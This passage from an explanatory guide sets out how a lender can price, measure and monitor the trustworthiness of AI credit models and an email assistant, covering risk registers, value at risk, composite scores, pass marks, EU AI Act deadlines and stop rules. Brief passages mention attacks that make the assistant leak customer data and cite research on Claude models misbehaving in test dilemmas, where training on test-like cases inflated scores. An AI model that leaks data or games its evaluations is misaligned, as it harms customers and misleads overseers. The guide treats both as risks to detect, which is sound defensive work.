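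| Value before other costs | $36,200 | $49,800 |

If each faulty email costs $20, the published formula understates the assistant's value. If each costs $60, the formula would show a gain of about $28,000 when the assistant was losing the lender about $11,000.

Ali and colleagues tried the framework at a global bank. In one use, a language model rewrote internal procedures to a standard format. The people responsible for ten procedures estimated that rewriting each by hand would take 27.4 hours on average. Correcting the output of the system's first version took an estimated 10.6 hours. Only seven documents had results for the second version, and for those the estimated average fell from 25.0 hours by hand to 2.9 hours of correction, a reduction of 88%.

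Nobody timed the work, and the estimates for manual rewriting were all 17, 25 or 33 hours, so they were probably rough guesses. The improvement from the first version to the second is more credible because it appeared in every document that had results for both. But nobody graded whether the new procedures were correct, and one that omitted a legal requirement could cost the bank far more than the 22 hours saved were worth.

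The models were also used to draft parts of credit memos. Human graders found unsupported claims in 1.6% of Gemini 2.5's sentences and 3.2% of Llama 4's, but Llama 4 caught 95% of breaches of the bank's credit policy, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5. The pilot didn't record sample sizes or margins of error, so these results are more useful for illustrating the method than for comparing the models. Ali and colleagues also combined the metrics into an index, and which model scored higher depended on the weights. Llama 4 led by 2.59 to 2.45 with equal weights, while Gemini 2.5 led by 2.62 to 2.37 when unsupported claims and citations counted for more.

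### A risk register for the lender

Technical risk is how likely a system is to behave outside its specification, and how serious that would be. Business risk is the effect of that behaviour on the organisation's money, legal position, operations or reputation. A serious technical fault may have almost no business effect, for example if the explanation software fails only for approved applicants, who don't get a letter of reasons. In the modelled recession, by contrast, the lender loses more money even though the loan model's error rates don't change.

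A risk register is a list of possible failures, with a named person responsible for each. It records both kinds of risk on the same line. The lender's register might start with one line for each trust property.

| Property | Metric | Technical failure | Business consequence | Owner | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Share of refusals that changing the named factors would reverse | Letters omit a main reason | Breach of the rules on refusal letters, more appeals | Head of compliance | Below 90% |
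| Absence of unfair bias | Difference between groups in the share of good payers refused | Model separates good and bad risks poorly in group B | Lost customers, legal claims | Head of lending | Above 5 points |
| Robustness | Actual defaults divided by predicted defaults, among approved borrowers | Probabilities no longer match outcomes | More unpaid loans | Chief risk officer | Above 1.15 |
| Transparency | Share of 50 sampled decisions that an auditor can reconstruct | Logs omit the model version or inputs | Lender can't defend a decision to a court or regulator | Head of operations | Below 96% |

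A warning level is the point at which the owner must investigate. It should leave time to act, so it will usually be stricter than the level at which the lender must stop using the model. Two metrics would already have reached their warning levels, because changing the named factors reverses only 80% of refusals and the gap between groups A and B is 10 points.

The robustness warning would work in the modelled recession, when the ratio of actual to predicted defaults among approved borrowers would rise from 1.0 to about 1.5. But the lender would see the full rise only after the borrowers had defaulted. It could get an earlier warning by comparing first missed payments with the number it normally expects.

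Each line needs one owner with the authority to act. If the head of lending is responsible for the bias metric but only the data team can change the model, a warning may lead to discussion but no action.

### Putting a price on failures

The lender can price some of these risks with figures from earlier sections, assuming that it receives 10,000 applications a year.

| Item | Amount | Calculation |
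|---|---|---|
| Errors in a normal year | $3.764 million | 250 unpaid loans and 1,514 wrongful refusals |
| Additional errors in the modelled recession | $1.041 million | Default rate rises from 10% to 15% |
| Group B's higher rate of wrongful refusals | $164,000 | 164 good payers at $1,000 each |
| Large legal loss | $400,000 expected | 2% yearly chance of losing $20 million |

The amounts shouldn't be added together, because the $164,000 is already part of the $3.764 million and the lender pays the $1.041 million only in a recession. If one year in ten were a recession year, the expected cost would be about $104,000 a year.

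The lender would gain the $164,000 by lowering group B's false positive rate to match group A's, which would mean refusing 246 good payers in group B instead of 410. This gain depends on the lender having better information about applicants, such as rent records. If it approved more people without that information, some of them would default, and 19 additional unpaid loans would cost more than the 164 good ones earned.

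The legal loss is invented, but it shows why expected cost can be a poor guide. An expected cost of $400,000 a year is small beside the lender's $5.2 million profit on loans, before wages and other running costs. But that figure is an average over a 98% chance of losing nothing in a given year and a 2% chance of losing $20 million. If the lender has $12 million in capital, one such loss bankrupts it, and the chance of at least one over ten years is about 18%.

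Suppose better testing would halve the yearly chance to 1% but cost $300,000 a year. That is more than the expected saving of $200,000, but a lender might still sensibly pay it to reduce the risk of going out of business, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

Expected cost also undervalues fairness because it doesn't depend on who bears the errors. If the lender moved 164 wrongful refusals from group B to group A, its errors would still cost $3.764 million. The metric counts each wrongful refusal as $1,000, the profit the lender loses, whatever happens to the applicant. If each of the 410 good payers refused in group B had to borrow elsewhere and paid $1,500 more in interest, they would lose $615,000 in total, and none of it would appear in the lender's accounts.

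The lender could add some of these harms to its calculation, for example by counting $1,500 in lost interest for each applicant it wrongly refuses. But that figure doesn't include the loss of a home or the harm of unequal treatment, so the lender still needs a separate limit on each group's error rate.

European standards bodies draw the same distinction in a draft intended to support the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It explicitly does not cover managing risks to organisations. A lender that operates in Europe may therefore need two assessments, because a risk that barely affects its profits may seriously harm an applicant.

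### Frequency, severity and value at risk

Companies that want more than a single expected figure can simulate many possible years. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) recommends this over checklists and over heat maps, which rate risks as low, medium or high on a coloured grid. A heat map might put both the $164,000 gap and the $20 million legal loss in the same yellow square.

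Enríquez gives an example in which criminals tamper with the data of a ranking system so that it favours men over women. The main inputs are:

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Lost productivity per successful attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance that fines or judgments follow | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Cost of the fines or judgments | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

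Two further inputs describe the attackers' capability and the system's resistance, and with the values in the example, nearly every attack succeeds.

The expected annual loss is roughly the frequency of attacks times their severity. A common formula for averaging the lowest, most likely and highest estimates gives the most likely one four times the weight of each of the others. Using this formula, the expected loss is about $56,000 a year, based on 5.17 attacks that each cost $4,167 in productivity and, 80% of the time, another $8,333 in fines. Enríquez also simulated 1,000 years by drawing random values for each input and got $55,884.

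The simulation is more useful for showing how much yearly costs vary. A tenth of the simulated years cost less than $30,743, and another tenth cost more than $87,879. Analysts often summarise the bad years with value at risk, the loss that only a stated share of years should exceed, such as 5% of years at the 95% level.

Enríquez gives a value at risk of $81,589 at the 95% level. This is too low for the full simulation, in which a tenth of the years cost more than $87,879. Enríquez removed the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the years before calculating the figure, so the 95% point of the remaining years is the 86% point of all of them. About one year in seven would therefore cost more than the reported figure, instead of one in twenty. Discarding the worst years is a serious fault in a method used to identify the risk of bad years.

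The inputs also cap the loss in any year at $220,000, because they allow at most ten attacks costing at most $22,000 each. That may be reasonable for this small example, but a lender that copied the method could simulate a million years of losses and never include a $20 million court judgment.

Ordinary value at risk can miss such a loss too. For the lender's legal risk alone, value at risk at the 95% level is zero, because 98% of years have no loss. At the 99% level, it is $20 million. The average loss in the worst 5% of years, which is $8 million, is more informative. The lender should report that average alongside the chance of losing more than its capital.

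Risks can also occur together. Suppose a recession has a 10% chance each year and the legal loss a 2% chance. If they are independent, both will happen in only 0.2% of years. But refused applicants may be more likely to sue in a recession, when other lenders are refusing them too. If the legal loss happened only in recessions, both would happen in 2% of years. The expected total loss is the same in both cases, but two large losses in one year are ten times as likely in the second.

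Enríquez measures unfairness by the fines it could bring, partly because harm to people's rights is hard to price and regulators will eventually have to estimate it. This is practical for predicting what a company will pay, but it fails as a measure of harm whenever the law changes. When the US consumer finance regulator removed its effects test in 2026, expected fines for unintended discrimination fell, but the people lenders wrongly refused were no better off.

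Simulation is still better than a coloured grid if the lender keeps the worst years, tests several assumptions about how risks are connected, and finds evidence for its inputs. If nobody knows whether the yearly chance of the legal loss is 0.5% or 5%, its expected yearly cost could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1 million, and simulating more years won't narrow that range.

### Whether trust metrics pay

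Some trust metrics pay for themselves by reducing losses. If measuring the gap between groups leads the lender to close it, the lender gains up to $164,000 a year. Checking calibration in a recession could save about as much.

Trust metrics can also give a company access to customers. Suppose a partner bank would send the lender 2,000 applicants a year, but only if an independent auditor checked its model. At $524 per applicant, the referrals would be worth about $1 million a year, far more than the gain from closing the gap in group B.

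This has happened in computer security. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of SOC 2, an independent audit of how a company protects its customers' data. No law requires it, but large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers, and it became practically compulsory for companies that wanted to sell to them.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI companies have little commercial reason to do more than the law requires. Buyers can't tell a well-tested system from a poorly tested one with equally good marketing. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car. If one supplier charges $5 per application for a thoroughly tested credit model and another charges $4 for an untested one, a lender that can't see the difference will probably choose the cheaper model. The careful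 supplier then has to cut its testing or lose sales.

Publishing test results doesn't fully solve this. A supplier that documents its model's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue it, so it has a reason to say nothing. Buyers may also not believe published results that nobody has checked.

Investors seem to have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and measures opinions, so it isn't evidence that such companies earn more. Even if they did, the reason may be that profitable companies have more money to spend on testing.

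The argument that companies ignore trust metrics unless they are rewarded for using them is convincing for harms to other people and for qualities that buyers can't check. It is weaker for robustness, because the lender loses its own money when its model fails in a recession. Fairness is in between, because the lender has a financial reason to find the 164 good payers, but much less reason to reduce the harm to the other 246 if doing so costs more than it earns.

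Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification that also covers the benefits a system produces. Certification could help careful suppliers charge more, but only if the certificate reflects results that matter to buyers. A lender can already use its contracts to require error rates for each group, test conditions and notice of updates, and can reject suppliers that won't provide them. If enough buyers do this, suppliers will have a commercial reason to measure these things.

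## Combining metrics, setting pass marks and checking again after release

A lender that compares several models will rarely find one that is best on every metric, so it needs a rule for choosing between them. It should agree on the rule before it knows which model the rule would select.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose two models have these scores, where 1 is the best possible result.

| | Performance | Fairness | Robustness | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 50/25/25 |
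|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| Model H | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.813 | 0.820 |

Model H scores higher when performance, fairness and robustness have equal weights, and Model G scores higher when performance gets half the weight. If fairness and robustness share the rest equally, Model G overtakes Model H once performance counts for more than 43%. Choosing a weight of 45% instead of 40% would therefore change which model is bought, though few people could explain why performance deserves the higher weight.

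The scale matters as much as the weights. Some evaluators rescale each metric so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Model G would then score 1, 0 and 1, and would win by 0.67 to 0.33 even with equal weights. If a weak third model with scores of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 were added, it would lower the bottom of two of the scales, and Model H would win by 0.92 to 0.67.

Weighted scores work well when the weights represent real quantities. When a lender calculates expected cost, for example, each weight is the amount of money lost through one kind of error. Nobody has a similar way to convert between robustness and fairness.

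Setting minimum levels avoids the need for a weighted total. The lender could require a fairness score of at least 0.75 and then pick the best performer among the models that reach it, which would be Model H. A minimum is also a value judgement, and it rules out a model that scores 0.749 while keeping one that scores 0.751. But it prevents excellent performance from making up for a failure on fairness, and people can more easily discuss whether an error rate is acceptable than whether fairness should count for 25% or 33% of a total.

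A lender that isn't ready to set minimums can drop any model that another model matches or beats on every metric and beats on at least one. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier. Models G and H would both be on it, but a model with scores of 0.82, 0.78 and 0.79 would not, because Model H beats it on all three metrics.

The list does not show which of its models is best, and it becomes less useful as metrics are added. If ten models had unrelated scores, on average about three would remain on the list with two metrics, and about eight would remain with five.

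The lender can first use the list, with development data, to see how much performance it would lose with each possible minimum. It should then fix the minimums, choose the cheapest model that meets them, and test that model on data nobody has used.

### Published composite scores

The FRIES Trust Score, from *Benchmarking Trust* by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, expresses trust as a single number. It is named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. For each of these, a rater picks one to three risks and gives each risk three marks from 0 to 10. One mark is higher the less likely the risk is (O), one the less damage it would do (S), and one the easier it would be to detect (D).

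risk score = ∛(O × S × D)

A risk with marks of 4, 4 and 8 scores 5.04. The overall score is the weighted average of the five aspects, with equal weights unless the rater changes them.

Ten machine learning researchers used FRIES to rate three datasets and three models. DukeMTMC, a retracted dataset of video recorded on a university campus without the knowledge of the people in it, averaged 3.12. GPT-3, an early language model whose code and training data are not public, averaged 3.19. The averages are close, but the two have quite different problems. Two raters gave DukeMTMC a 5, and the safety ratings for YOLO, a program that detects objects in images, covered nearly the whole scale. The raters also found the middle of the scale ambiguous. FRIES scores are informed opinions about risks, so they can't replace measured error rates.

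Rutinowski and colleagues saw the danger of averaging and intended a zero for any aspect to mean that nobody should trust the system at all. But their printed algorithm sets only the affected aspect to zero, so with equal weights a model with 0 for fairness and 10 for everything else would score 8 out of 10. Some raters' overall scores for DukeMTMC were zero, which suggests that the software applied the intended rule even though the printed algorithm doesn't.

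SAFE, another composite, covers sustainability (meaning robustness to abnormal or manipulated data), accuracy, fairness and explainability. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a set of methods built on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to plot income inequality. Using the same kind of curve for all four may make their scales more comparable, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, so a listing is not evidence that a metric works.

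Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other scores could hide a rare disaster. Including safety can even raise the overall score of an agent that causes one. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaks customer data in one task out of 1,000. Its safety score, the share of tasks without a violation, is 0.999. Including that score would raise the agent's average from 0.90 to 0.925, even though the agent would leak data 40 times a year if it handled 40,000 emails.

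### Whether one property costs another

Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, compared four types of model and found that none was best on every measure. They used eight datasets, including data on mortgage applications, medical spending and household poverty.

| Model type | Accuracy | Faithfulness of explanations | Resistance to attack |
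|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (decision trees that correct one another's errors) | Best on seven of eight datasets | Often poor | Among the best |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | Often good, seldom best | Usually second best | Among the best |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | Relatively poor | Usually best | Relatively poor |
| Small neural network | Usually poor | Usually worst | Often worst |

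Some of this pattern may come from the metrics. Singh and colleagues produced the explanations with LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum. Logistic regression is already close to a weighted sum, so LIME was likely to describe it well. They also ran the attacks on only 20 records at a time.

The fairness metric was the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. On US mortgage applications, the ratio was 0.95 for gradient boosting and 0.25 for logistic regression, compared with 0.91 in the lenders' real decisions. The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because the lenders had approved 93.6% of these applications and a model that approved everyone would score a perfect 1.

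The researchers then reduced the bias substantially in every case by giving some training examples more weight. Accuracy usually fell only slightly for the two model types built from decision trees but often fell more for the neural network. Resistance to attack also tended to fall, sometimes markedly. Fairness got much worse when they tested the models on a different population, such as mortgage applicants from states outside the training data. A lender that expands into a new region should therefore repeat its bias tests there.

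The models in this study are small and old, and later work suggests that some trade-offs are avoidable. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* points out that equally accurate models can differ in fairness. The more accurate language models in Kelly and colleagues' tests were generally also more consistent, though Rabanser and colleagues saw only small gains in reliability. A supplier that says a trade-off made a poor fairness result inevitable should have to show the alternatives it tried.

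### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark is more credible if the lender sets it before testing, because people who have already seen a result of 21% can easily convince themselves that 22% is a reasonable limit. The lender should write down the metric, the test data, the limit and the reason for it.

Some limits come from comparing a model with the alternatives. Suppose the lender's old scorecard makes errors that cost $4.5 million per 10,000 applicants, and switching to the new model would cost $300,000. The new model is worth adopting only if its errors cost less than $4.2 million. In the test they cost $3.764 million, with a margin of error of about $280,000. Even at the top of that range, about $4.04 million, the cost is below the limit, so the model passes.

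Other limits are judgements, such as the one suggested in the section on bias, that no group should have more than 20% of its good payers refused. The lender can't derive that number from its costs, so it should take legal advice and ask people from the affected groups. The model refuses 25% of good payers in group B, so it fails this limit.

Suppose a new version that uses rent records refuses 312 of group B's 1,640 good payers, or 19.0%. The margin of error is 1.9 points, so the true rate could be as high as 20.9%, and this version fails too. It could refuse at most 297 of these good payers and still pass.

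If the lender ignored the margin, a model whose true rate was exactly 20% would pass about half the time. Using the unfavourable end of the margin reduces that to about 2.5%, but good models can also fail. A model with a true rate of 18% would pass only about 56% of the time with 1,640 good payers, but about 99% of the time with four times as many. A supplier that is confident in its model therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

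### Twenty tests at once

Chance failures add up across pass marks just as they do across comparisons between groups. If a good system had a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests and had to pass them all, the lender would reject it nearly two-thirds of the time.

The usual remedy for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one would raise an alarm only at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even when the tests are related because they use the same applicants.

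Whether to use it depends on which mistake the lender wants to avoid. If a system has to pass every test, adding tests doesn't make it easier for a bad system to pass, because a system that truly exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit. Relaxing each limit to help good systems would also let more bad ones pass. The lender should instead drop metrics that wouldn't change its decision and use larger samples for the rest.

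When the lender tests many candidates and keeps whichever one passes, the chance that a model passes by luck increases. If 20 models all had a true rate of exactly 20%, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. In this case the lender does need to use a stricter level for each model or test the winner again on fresh data.

### What EU law requires

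Lenders in Europe might hope that the law would supply the pass marks. The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope explains. Such systems must meet the requirements in the European Commission's *Article 15*. In outline, they must:

- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently throughout their life
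- come with instructions that declare their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it
- be as resilient as possible to errors and faults
- resist attempts to manipulate them
- if they keep learning in use, limit the risk that biased outputs distort their later training.

The article contains no numbers and doesn't name the metrics. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity rules. A supplier might try to meet the duty to declare accuracy by citing the 82.4% from the first section, so a lender should ask for error rates at the threshold it will use.

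These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't change. A private lender could avoid the new duties by keeping an old model unchanged, even when monitoring shows that it needs replacing.

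The same regulation makes some checks easier. It lets companies that use high-risk systems, not just those that supply them, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took a measure they described as exceptional and temporary to speed up the work. A year later, they had published only one of the standards for the Act, on quality management.

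CEN has changed which part of its trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, covers accuracy, so older references may give the wrong part number. It originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Parts 1 to 3 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. On 4 August, CEN began separate parts on accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). The German standards catalogue lists no draft of either. It lists a draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes a standard on transparency.

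Part 4 will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain a pass mark for loans. Lenders will probably have to set and defend their own limits even after CEN finishes it.

### Why good results go out of date

A passing result describes a model at the time it was tested, and the result can become obsolete when the data change, for example during a recession. Using the model can also make its metrics harder to calculate or trust.

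Once the lender ends its trial and starts using the model, it learns the outcomes of the 7,736 people it approves but not of the 2,264 it refuses, so it can no longer calculate the true positive rate, false positive rate or precision. It can still calculate the default rate among approved borrowers, which is 250 out of 7,736, or 3.2%.

That rate can stay the same while the model gets much worse. Suppose the model becomes stricter the next year, missing only 200 defaulters but refusing 3,000 good payers. The default rate among approved borrowers is 200 out of 6,200, still 3.2%, but the cost of errors has risen from $3.764 million to $4.8 million.

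To see this, the lender could approve a random 5% of the people it would normally refuse. These 113 loans would lose a total of about $260,000 on average, and would let the lender estimate the default rate among refused applicants to within about 9 percentage points. Testing loans just above the threshold, at a default risk of 12%, would cost only $200 per loan on average, but would provide no information about applicants with a risk of 40%. Lending to people who will probably default can also harm them, so the lender should limit the size of these loans. Records from other lenders cost less, but they cover only the refused applicants whom another lender approved.

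Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for dying cancer patients. It builds a model of survival and reserves treatment for the patients who are likely to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most.

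Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 80 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. After the hospital starts using the model, the first number stays at 80 and the second falls to 20. Thirty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.80 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

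The opposite can happen when using a model helps people. If the lender phones its riskiest borrowers and helps them plan their repayments, fewer of them default and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. Retraining it on those outcomes could make it underestimate how likely these borrowers are to default without help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the kind of treatment decision they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless, because if its predictions remain correct after doctors change the treatment, the change has made no difference to the outcomes. A lender can separate the model's accuracy from the effect of the phone calls by randomly choosing which of the riskiest borrowers to call.

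Test results can become misleading when developers use the same test set too often. Suppose they try 50 changes that do nothing, and chance moves each version's accuracy up or down with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On average, the best version will look about 0.45 points better than the original, and the improvement will disappear on new data. The lender should keep one test set that developers never see and use it only for final decisions.

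A hidden test set doesn't help if developers train a model on cases of the same kind. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. If a supplier has tuned its email assistant on examples like those in the lender's refund test, the lender should also test it on complaints, address changes and other requests that need the same care.

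### A monitoring schedule and stop rules

The lender's schedule should depend on how quickly each problem can do harm and how soon evidence of it appears. It might look like this:

- Every day: the share of applicants refused, the share of files with missing data, and refunds without an identity check.
- Every month: first missed payments compared with the number expected, and staff marks for a random sample of the email assistant's replies.
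- Every quarter: actual and predicted defaults, the reasons in refusal letters, the completeness of the logs, and a fixed set of attacks on the assistant.
- Every year: the full set of tests on new data, including the outcomes of the randomly approved applicants. These are needed to compare wrongful refusals between groups.
- After any change to a model, its instructions, its data or the threshold: the affected tests, before customers encounter the new version.

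Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the lender checked 20 metrics monthly, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get about 12 false alarms a year. The stricter 0.25% level would reduce this to about one every 20 months, but real problems would take longer to detect. The lender can use the 5% level for warnings that only lead to an investigation, and require stronger evidence before it stops a system.

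The risk register already contains warning levels for the loan model. Stop rules add a more serious level and say what happens next.

| Metric | Warning | Stop | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that changing the named factors would reverse | Below 90% | Below 75% | Staff write the refusal letters |
| Gap between groups in good payers refused | Above 5 points | Above 8 points | Loan officers review every refusal |
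| Actual defaults divided by predicted defaults, among approved borrowers | Above 1.15 | Lower end of the margin of error above 1.3 | Correct the probabilities before making new loans |
| Sampled decisions that an auditor can reconstruct | Below 96% | Below 80% | No automatic refusals |
| Leaks of customer data by the email assistant | An attack that partly succeeds | One confirmed leak | Switch off the assistant |

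In the modelled recession, the margin of error for the default ratio runs from about 1.35 to 1.65, so the lender would stop. For leaks, it shouldn't wait for statistical evidence, because a single leak shows that the safeguards can fail.

Stopping the model is only safe if the alternative is better. An old scorecard may have the same fault in a recession as the model, and loan officers who haven't decided a case alone for two years may be out of practice. The lender should test its fallback as well, and give one person the authority to switch to it without calling a meeting.

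Checking a system again after release also requires deciding when a repaired system counts as a new one. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system whose supplier retrains it overnight for a month during an outbreak, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless to doctors. The supplier insists it is the same system, while many doctors want a full reassessment.

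Ferrario proposes comparing the system's purpose, the list of requirements it must meet, and an overall level of trustworthiness that combines them. The list is more useful to a lender, since an overall level could hide the loss of explanations, just as accuracy did. If a repair changes the model's purpose, its inputs or the way it produces reasons, the lender should repeat every test. After a smaller repair, it can repeat only the tests that the change could affect, using the original pass marks and data that the developers did not use to make the repair.
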